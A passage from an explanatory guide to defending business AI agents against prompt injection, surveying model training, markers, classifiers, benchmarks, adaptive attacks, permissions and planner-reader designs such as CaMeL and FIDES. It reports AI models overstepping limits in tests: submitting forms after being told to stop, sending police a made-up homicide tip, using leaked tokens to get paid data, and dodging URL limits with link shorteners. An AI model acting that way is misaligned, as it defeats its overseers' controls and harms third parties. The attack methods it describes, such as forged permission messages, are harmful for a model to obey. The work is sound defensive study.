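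Marlow can solve this by keeping the customers' words out of the report workbook. If the script accepts only categories from the list, the workbook contains only ticket numbers, dates, products and categories. An agent can format that workbook or draw charts from it without reading anything a stranger wrote. Managers who want to see examples of complaints can look up the ticket numbers in the ticket system.

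Supplier price lists and industry figures need similar treatment. A script can copy the values from the expected cells and leave out everything else, including formatting, comments and hidden sheets. This would have removed the instructions in CellShock and both versions of the false exchange rate, unless they were in one of the expected cells, so the script should also reject text in any cell that should hold a number.

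Marlow should also have the framework check each formula before the agent writes it to a cell. A ticket report needs only a few functions, such as COUNTIF and SUM. Allowing only those is safer than blocking a list of dangerous functions, because the list may omit one, as Anthropic's omits HYPERLINK.

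## How far model training and filters stop injected instructions

Checking each formula protects a spreadsheet even after a hostile ticket has fooled the agent. It would be better if the agent ignored the hostile text, and three protections make that more likely. Developers can train the model to give outside text less authority, the framework can mark that text, or a separate program can screen it before the model reads it. The best models now resist nearly all known attacks in a standard test. But all three protections do much worse against an attacker who can keep adjusting the attack.

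### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers call the ranking of instructions by role the *instruction hierarchy*. Standing instructions rank above the user's request, and tool results have no authority. The model has to learn this ranking from examples.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train a model to ignore injected instructions. StruQ separates the user's request from outside data and trains the model on examples where the right response follows only the request. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injected instruction. Meta SecAlign, a later version, adds a separate role for untrusted text.

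The researchers' own method uses a model's mistakes to train it. They insert instructions into tool results and record what the model would do next. When it would follow the inserted instructions, a stronger model explains why that action is wrong and what it could lead to. The researchers then train the first model on these explanations and the correct actions, so that it learns to recognize attacks that look different from its training examples.

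OpenAI does something similar with its large models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, an AI model that generates attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks GPT-Red placed in outside content, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure resistance to attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach at a real company.

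### Marking outside text

The framework can also make outside text look different from everything else in the context. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed this in 2024 under the name *spotlighting*, in three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text, and the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in between.
- Datamarking replaces the spaces with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text.
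- Encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64, which a capable model can read but which doesn't look like an instruction.

An attacker who knows the delimiter can type a fake closing marker, so the framework should use a new delimiter each time. Encoding the text is harder to get around, but a weaker model may misread it.

In the Microsoft tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. Similar warnings and markers barely helped against Wu and colleagues' fake mail faults, because those attacks only required the model to treat the email's claims as true.

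### Screening text before the model reads it

An injection classifier scores each piece of text on how much it resembles an attack, and the framework withholds anything that scores above a chosen threshold. As with phishing filters, a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar layer, used in the company's products, that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

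Many classifiers for email use data from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants attacked a protected email assistant. They had to make it send a particular message to a particular address, and could revise their emails after each failure. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analyzed the cleaned data:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
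|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Got past the defenses | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Made the assistant call a tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Succeeded completely | 0.814% | 0.337% |

About half the emails got past the defenses, but few of them did what the attacker wanted. That still left roughly 3,300 working attacks.

A classifier can look very good on these emails. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how far a suspect text *x′* has moved from a clean version *x*:

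Drift(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x′*) / (‖*f*(*x*)‖ ‖*f*(*x′*)‖)

Here *f* produces the embedding. The drift is 0 if both lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. On 51,603 pairs of texts, this method was 91% to 96% accurate and wrongly flagged 1.7% to 5.5% of clean texts, depending on the embedding model. But the method needs a clean version for comparison, and Marlow doesn't have one when a stranger writes for the first time. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design text to get past the embedding.

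### Detecting the stages of an attack

Hashmi and colleagues tried to predict how far each contest email would get. An attack has to get past the defenses, make the agent call a tool, and get the right address and content into that call. A detector that recognizes these stages separately might catch an attack at one stage after missing it at another.

They tested their detectors in two ways. In the first, they divided all the emails at random into training and test sets, so both sets contained similar attacks. In the second, they trained on Phase 1 and tested on the later attacks of Phase 2. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged emails that are correct) with recall *R*:

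F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| What the detector had to predict | F1, random test set | F1, later attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the defenses | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| The assistant calls a tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| The attack succeeds completely | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| The address is the attacker's, once the assistant has called a tool | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| The content is what the attacker wanted, once the assistant has called a tool | 0.874 | 0.814 |

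The detectors had largely learned what Phase 1 attacks looked like. Even with the best possible threshold for Phase 2, their F1 score for complete success would have been only 0.024. A company that tests a filter on a random sample of old attacks will overestimate how well the filter handles new ones.

The last two rows look much better, which is why Hashmi and colleagues recommend checking the details of each tool call. But on another measure of how well it separated right addresses from wrong ones, the detector scored 0.625 on the later attacks, and guessing would score 0.5. The F1 may be high partly because most of these calls had the right address anyway. Marlow doesn't need a prediction here, because ordinary software can compare the address with a list.

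False alarms were also a problem. A detector trained on two collections of attacks flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts, such as technical instructions or discussions of security, that contained suspicious words. Adding similar harmless texts to its training data cut the rate to 0.6%.

The researchers' complete system, set to raise few false alarms, did better on average than five published detectors. But on one collection of 1,272 attacks it caught only 2.33%, while GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model asked to judge each text, caught 75.16% with about as few false alarms. An attacker who knew how the system worked could also weaken it by padding an email with words it associated with harmless mail, such as "please" and "minutes".

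### How AgentDojo measures resistance

Researchers have to attack a working agent to find out what it does with the emails a filter misses, because the filter's score doesn't show this. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that many later studies use or adapt. It has four simulated environments: a bank, a travel agency, the chat program Slack, and an office with email, calendar and file storage.

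Each environment has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and each pair is one security case. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases, and the bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 security cases.

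In each case, the agent works on the user's task and finds the planted instructions in something a tool returns, such as an email. A program then checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account. The researchers didn't use a language model to grade the results because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the grader too.

AgentDojo reports three scores:

- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
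- *utility under attack*, the share of security cases where it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- *targeted attack success rate*, the share where the attacker's goal is met.

A company needs to consider an agent's usefulness and security together, because an agent that refused to read email would be very secure but useless for handling it. In 2024, the models solved less than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tool results.

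More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Attacks rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing a login code. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, because a defense can easily stop a fixed set of attacks and still fail against others.

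### What the 2026 tests found

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Gray Swan collected attacks from public contests and kept about 1,800 that worked across several models. The attacks try to steal data, delete it, take over systems or make payments. They don't change in response to the model being tested, but the attacker gets several attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

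1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.4% of single attempts, so the formula predicts a 5.8% success rate over 15 attempts. The measured rate was 4.8%. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts help attackers a little less than the formula predicts.

Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. No attack succeeded when it worked through tools, as Marlow's agent does. The rate was 4.1% when it controlled a screen by clicking and typing, which is another reason to give an office agent direct tools. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's extra protections against injection. In 23% of runs, though, another safeguard switched the work to an older Claude model, which was about as resistant.

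OpenAI reports a failure rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a threefold improvement, whereas the failure rate against GPT-Red fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The tests count attempts differently, but the difference in improvement suggests that training against one attacker protects less well against others.

According to Anthropic's card, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 9.2%, and most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and the model described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

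Two tests of business agents found much higher rates. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Google Sheets and PayPal. An automated attacker revised each attack for up to ten rounds against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks unchanged against eight other combinations of framework and model, so the attacks were not adapted to those targets.

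Across 1,998 tasks with an outside attacker, the attack success rate ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's agent software with Gemini 3 Pro. The rate also varied by framework when the model was the same. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Although OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate, 42.4% of attacks succeeded in its workflow tasks.

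These rates probably overstate the risk from email alone, because some attacks changed the agent's tools or skill files, which a stranger who can only send email usually can't do. Those attacks also worked more often than attacks placed in ordinary content. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

The other test comes from Alice, which also sells AI security services. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) ran eight models through 147 business scenarios three times each, using fixed attacks. A jury of eight AI models scored each run for security, and a model failed a scenario if any run scored below 7 out of 10. On average, the models failed 75% of the scenarios.

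In one scenario, an outside party's cover memo falsely claimed that a confidential legal analysis was no longer protected. Seven of the eight models included the analysis in their summaries. The scenarios also cover look-alike domains and other deception, so this test measures more than resistance to hidden commands.

Newer models did better in a retest. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, failing 24% of the scenarios according to Alice's table but 17% according to Alice's text. GPT-5.6 was next, failing 38%.

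| Test | Models or agents | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 per scenario | No | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | 15 per scenario | No | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 per scenario | No | 9.2% |
| DTap | Eight agents | One prepared attack per task | Beforehand, against another agent | 17.7% to 55.7% |
| ENT-IPI Bench, retest | Seven models | Three runs per scenario | No | 24% to 70% |

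The tests used different attacks and different definitions of failure, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. If Marlow compares two models, it should use results from the same test with the same number of attempts.

### When the attacker can adapt

Anthropic warns in the same card that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. A defender can prepare for known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defense and then write a new attack.

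*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defenses, including spotlighting, Meta SecAlign and Meta's Prompt Guard classifier. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

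Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed and learned attacks. Their training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against a small Llama model from 7.59% to 1.26%. They also tested RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by trial and error. Its attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against Meta SecAlign and less than 20% of the time against their own model. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still many times higher than for the fixed attacks.

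The number of attempts can matter as much as their quality. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, so results from one setting are a poor guide to another.

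### The argument that injection will always work

Better training and more testing might eventually close these gaps, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that one part of the problem would remain. Suppose an employee emails Marlow's agent to ask for a travel refund and writes that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should help only if the approval is real, but a false claim can use exactly the same words as a true one.

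Their proof compares two such situations. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same evidence and the action is harmful. The agent sees the same thing both times, so it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both. It then wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *q* and carries out the attack with probability *q*. The two error rates add up to

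(1 − *q*) + *q* = 1

Lowering one error therefore raises the other by the same amount, no matter how intelligent the model is. For example, an agent that always refuses is safe from this attack, but it can't help the honest employee either.

The proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that every system has such a pair. If the agent can look up the approval in a system that the sender can't edit, the evidence in the two situations differs and the proof no longer applies. Similarly, a phone call can distinguish a real change of banks by Calder from a thief's false claim of one. The researchers reply that each check covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing new ones.

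Researchers also tested current defenses on 4,200 pairs of professional emails that were identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that someone had already authorized the assistant to act, while in the other it was neutral, such as saying that an automatic confirmation would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

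This result is limited evidence against classifiers, because they saw only the emails and not the user's request, which determined whether a reply was allowed. Some of the emails asked only for a confirmation of receipt. So the test shows that a filter can't judge who has authority, but it doesn't show that a filter would miss an email asking for passwords.

The results for training are more worrying. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model still replied to about half the emails. The version trained with SecAlign replied to 85.1% of the neutral emails and 88.2% of those claiming authority. In a separate test with LLMail-Inject emails, neither model sent anything, but the SecAlign version warned the user about only 54.6% of the attacks, while the ordinary model warned about 89.8%. Training a model to ignore suspicious text may also make it less likely to warn users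 about that text.

Finally, the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4.6 write attacks against an email assistant running on the same model. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate series of up to 15 emails and could learn from each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, while the original emails had succeeded in 0.67%. Most often, it forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The assistant had identified the original email as an injection, but it accepted the forged message as the user's own words.

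That is strong evidence that current models judge authority badly, but weaker evidence that nothing can be done about it. The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, which a stranger usually wouldn't. The assistant could also have followed a simple rule of accepting permission only from the user's direct request, never from a quoted email. This rule would sometimes block a real approval, a tradeoff that follows from the proof. For Marlow, that would be a minor inconvenience, because an employee who has approved something by email can repeat the approval directly to the agent.

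Clearer instructions helped in tests that involved no attack. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to write to an outsider, which was not permitted. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. Marlow's standing instructions should therefore list what the agent may not do as well as what it may do.

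### Whether lower success rates deter attackers

Making successful attacks rarer could discourage criminals, even if some will always work. In LLMail-Inject, participants needed about 120 submissions per success in Phase 1 and about 300 in Phase 2. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. If an unknown sender sent Marlow 300 strange emails, someone would probably notice and block the sender.

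However, a criminal could make all the failed attempts on a private copy of an agent and send Marlow only the email that worked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the most effective emails written against Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to assistants running other models. The emails worked 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2, and 63.3% on GPT-5.4, the most resistant of the three.

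Criminals can also spread their attempts across many companies. If an email succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it to 1,000 similar agents can expect one success, and no single company sees anything unusual. With $48,200 at stake, as in the Calder example, each email would be worth about $48 on average. Sending one costs far less, so the attack could still be profitable at a 0.1% success rate.

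Lower success rates still reduce the damage. If criminals send the same number of emails and a tenth as many succeed, companies lose about a tenth as much. Marlow should therefore prefer a resistant model, and use a filter if its false alarms are manageable. With one success in 1,000 attempts, Marlow could let the agent label mail unattended, since an employee can correct a wrong label. The same rate would be too high for an agent that could send payments, because a single success could cost the company $48,200.

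## Limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text

If one hostile email in a thousand will fool Marlow's agent, Marlow should decide in advance how much damage that email can do. It can restrict what the agent's account can do and keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. These measures work even when the model fails to detect an attack, but they make the agent less useful.

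### Separate accounts and narrow permissions

An agent that uses an employee's login can reach everything the employee can. Marlow can instead create a separate account for each job, starting with no access and adding only what the job needs. Marlow can then see in the activity log which actions were the agent's, and can shut off the account without locking any employee out.

A *permission scope* is the set of operations that an account or access token allows. Each additional email scope makes a different kind of damage possible.

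| Scope | What a fooled agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Read | Put false information in a summary |
| Label | Hide an urgent message in the wrong folder |
| Draft | Write a misleading reply that an employee may send |
| Send | Email company data, or phishing, to anyone |
| Delete | Destroy messages |
| Change settings | Create a rule that forwards all future mail to the attacker |

With some email services, permission to write drafts also allows sending. In that case, the framework can withhold the access token from the model and provide only a tool that saves drafts.

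The framework can also request a new token for each run, valid for perhaps ten minutes. Anyone who steals the token then has little time to use it, though the short lifetime doesn't limit what the agent does during those ten minutes. Sophos, a security vendor, describes a program called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and enforces a list of allowed operations that the model can't override. The program is better suited to agents that developers run on their own computers than to one that runs remotely around the clock, as Marlow's does.

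### Recipients, web addresses and records

Marlow's ticket report always goes to the same managers, so the framework can store their addresses and give the model no way to enter a recipient.

The inbox job is harder, because new customers write every day. Letting the agent reply only to the person who wrote may look safe, but in an attack that person is the attacker. A limit on recipients therefore has to come with a limit on data, which can depend on whose message started the task:

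- For an email from a stranger, the agent can read the price list and the public manuals.
- For an email that passes DMARC and comes from a known customer's address, it can also read that customer's orders and tickets.
- For a request from an employee, it can read what the job requires, until it opens an outsider's email. The framework then reduces its access to the records that concern that outsider.

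With these limits, Varonis' test agent would have had no passwords to send to "Dan". A thief who took over a customer's mailbox could still get that customer's records, but not any other customer's.

An agent should also be limited to a list of approved web addresses, since it can leak stolen data by including it in an address it writes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a travel assistant that may open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it writes itself.

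### Models that work around restrictions

Marlow could write all these limits into the agent's standing instructions, but written limits can fail even without an attacker, as they did with Summer Yue's inbox. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish its task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

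In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page. In another run, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A tool that could fill in forms but not submit them would have prevented the submissions in both runs.

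Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server directly and get data that the government charges for. The tokens allowed more than the web page let visitors do. Marlow would make the same mistake if it hid the "pay" button from its agent but left a token with payment rights in a file the agent could read.

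Even a limit in software can fail if it checks the wrong thing. Anthropic restricted the length of web addresses in some of its tools, partly to block injection attacks, but several models got around the limit by using free link-shortening services. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked those services too.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also tested automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. New cases may be harder to catch than known ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can miss an attack. Withholding the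 account's permission to send mail is more reliable, because the model then can't send mail from it however many times it tries.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule gives companies a quick way to check a proposed agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
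- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes inside the company, so the rule applies to payments as well as data leaks.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot". Without [A], the bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders. Without [B], it runs in a test environment with no real data. Without [C], it can send a new message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Only the last version is practical for Marlow's inbox, which exists to receive mail from strangers.

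The rule is easy to apply, but it treats very different agents alike. An agent that reads Marlow's inbox and labels messages has all three properties, because labeling an email changes something. The rule therefore requires supervision for this agent, which can at worst misfile a message, just as it does for one that can wire $48,200.

The rule can also be too lenient. If thieves take over Calder Motors' mailbox, their email comes from a sender Marlow trusts, so an agent restricted to trusted senders would read it. An agent that can only read and summarize satisfies the rule but may still give a manager a false phone number. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation, ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

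A new session counts as a fresh start under the rule, but untrusted text can carry over from one session to the next. Suppose Marlow's inbox agent summarizes a hostile email, and the invoice agent later reads the summary as an internal note. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which an instruction planted in a database passes from one agent to another and causes an email agent to leak private information. Preventing this requires keeping a record of the text's origin attached to the text.

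### One model plans and another reads

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. The planner receives the user's request and has the tools, but never sees untrusted text. The reader, which has no tools, reads that text and answers the planner's questions. Ordinary software stores the answers under names like "invoice_1", which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the answers themselves.

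A hidden instruction in an email can therefore change the reader's answer, but it can't make the planner add a step. Changing the answer may be enough for a thief. If the plan includes a payment and the account number comes from the email, the thief can redirect the money by getting the reader to return a different number.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a check on the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. Suppose a Marlow employee writes "pay the invoice Anna sent". Anna works at Calder, and a thief has taken over her mailbox and changed the account number on the invoice.

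1. The planner receives only the request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = find_email(sender="Anna", about="invoice")
invoice = ask_reader("What are the account and amount?", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches two labels, one for where the email came from and one for who may read it.
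3. The interpreter gives the email to the reader, which returns an account number and an amount. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward customer files, nothing happens, because the program has no line for that.
4. The account number and the amount inherit the email's labels, so the interpreter treats both as untrusted.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that someone at Marlow has written for this tool. The policy finds that the account number came from an email and refuses the payment.

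A legitimate invoice from Anna would fail in the same way, so the program needs a different source for the account number. Marlow can require the program to look up the supplier by the sender's authenticated address and take the account number from the vendor master file. The policy would then accept account numbers from that file, even though an email determined which row to read. At worst, a hostile email could cause a payment to another approved supplier.

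The amount raises the same problem. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted. Marlow's program could satisfy this rule by taking the amount from the matching purchase order.

### How labels combine

Tracking data this way is called *information-flow control*, and security researchers developed it long before there were language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining labels. If the agent produces a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

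Origins(*z*) = Origins(*x*) ∪ Origins(*y*)

Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*)

If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, anyone who could have influenced *x* or *y* could have influenced *z*, and only people allowed to read both *x* and *y* may read *z*. The agent may send *z* only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

For example, Marlow and Calder may read Calder's emails, and Marlow and Harrow may read Harrow's contract. If a draft reply to Calder draws on both, only Marlow may read it, so the framework won't send it to Calder. This works no matter how an attacker got the contract's contents into the draft, but only if someone labeled the contract correctly.

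### How FIDES differs from CaMeL

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, Microsoft's version of the idea. Its planner chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance. The FIDES framework hides untrusted results from the planner by showing it only a name for each one.

When the planner needs information from a hidden email, it can open the email, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions, such as payments, after that. Alternatively, the planner can have the reader answer a question about the email in a restricted form, such as yes or no. If Marlow's planner has the reader check whether an email reports a leak, it receives only "yes" and can open a repair ticket without opening the email.

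A yes-or-no answer cannot contain a hidden instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. But if the planner asks whether the manager has approved a payment, an attacker can steal money just by getting the reader to answer "yes". Marlow should use restricted answers to sort mail, and check approvals in its own records.

### Security and usefulness scores

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with its policies on.

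In 2026, Garby, Gordon and Sands reran the banking tasks with CaMeL and reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, as long as its policies were on. They also explain why separation alone isn't enough. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needed a tool the user's task would never call for, so a plan written in advance stopped it. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed. Marlow's invoice job would be like those 47 if its agent could pay.

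The policies also block honest work. This table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL with policies | 70.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% | 28.6% |

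The CaMeL figures come from Nikolaou and colleagues, who used Claude Haiku 4.5, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Garby and colleagues also measured 37.5% for CaMeL in banking, about half what it achieved without policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a higher figure, 67%, for CaMeL across all of AgentDojo.

Better models will recover some of this loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner could fix. The policies blocked another 17 under both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it. A better planner can help with those only if the policies permit some way to do the task.

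Tallam and Miller, who work at a security startup, argue that CaMeL is less useful because it treats every action involving untrusted data as equally risky. They would allow read-only actions after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before changes inside the user's own environment, and reserve the full checks for payments, outgoing email and anything irreversible. They haven't tested this approach, but it would let Marlow's agent label mail without the precautions a payment needs.

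Separation also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and warnings, partly because it has to write a program for each request. Tallam and Miller estimate, from published GPT-4 response times, that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay might annoy someone waiting for an answer, but it hardly matters for processing invoices.

### Successors in 2026

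*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like FIDES. An agent without labels can't be trusted to act alone, so a careful company makes a person approve every consequential action. The researchers therefore counted how many tasks each agent finished without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner what the policies are, and it finished 59.1%.

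Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a colleague emails a list of ten chores, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does all ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). A user who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction in it has approved the instruction too.

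Other successors check the entire plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, can enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's policies don't naturally express because they check one tool call at a time. Marlow could require

**AG**(pay ⇒ matched)

**AG** means "at every point on every path through the plan", so the rule forbids any plan that could reach a payment before the three-way match. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't expected to handle. *SPA* (2026) also checks the plan in advance, but it calls the planner only once per request, so it doesn't try again after rejecting a plan.

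Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, has the best combined results for completing tasks and resisting attacks, though only on the banking tasks. It completed roughly twice as many of them as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The researchers used a proof checker to prove that the rules for its labels are correct.

They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program can start with a public note that reads "the balance is high" and erase it if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the note, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret and lets the agent send it. An outsider who can only send email doesn't write the program, so these gaps are a smaller risk to Marlow than mistakes in its own policies.

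All these results come from research prototypes tested on benchmarks. In a real company, someone has to label the data and write a policy for every tool, and a wrong label can let an attack through.

### False data in a permitted field

An attacker who can't change an agent's plan can still change the data the plan uses. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. If one of the emails contains an instruction to produce an empty summary, the agent will send an empty summary. If the email contains a false delivery date instead, the coworker will receive the false date.

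*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a reader that drafts replies can do more harm. The draft could contain sensitive data the reader was given, or new hidden instructions for the recipient's own assistant. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injected instruction gets the reader to copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Labels can block that leak if the notes are labeled correctly. They can't detect a false delivery date, because the customer is allowed to read the reply and the reply is supposed to contain a date.

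False data can also determine which branch of a plan runs. Suppose Marlow's plan sends safety complaints to a manager and everything else to the repair queue. If an email gets the reader to answer "not a safety complaint", it goes to the repair queue, even though every step was permitted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that policies are hard to write for agents that control a screen, because a click might pay a bill or close a window, and a policy for clicks can't distinguish the two. With a payment tool, a policy can check the recipient.

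Marlow can reduce the damage by accepting only values it can check, such as an order number that exists or a quantity no larger than the one delivered. It can't check free text, such as a summary, this way.

### "Do what this email asks"

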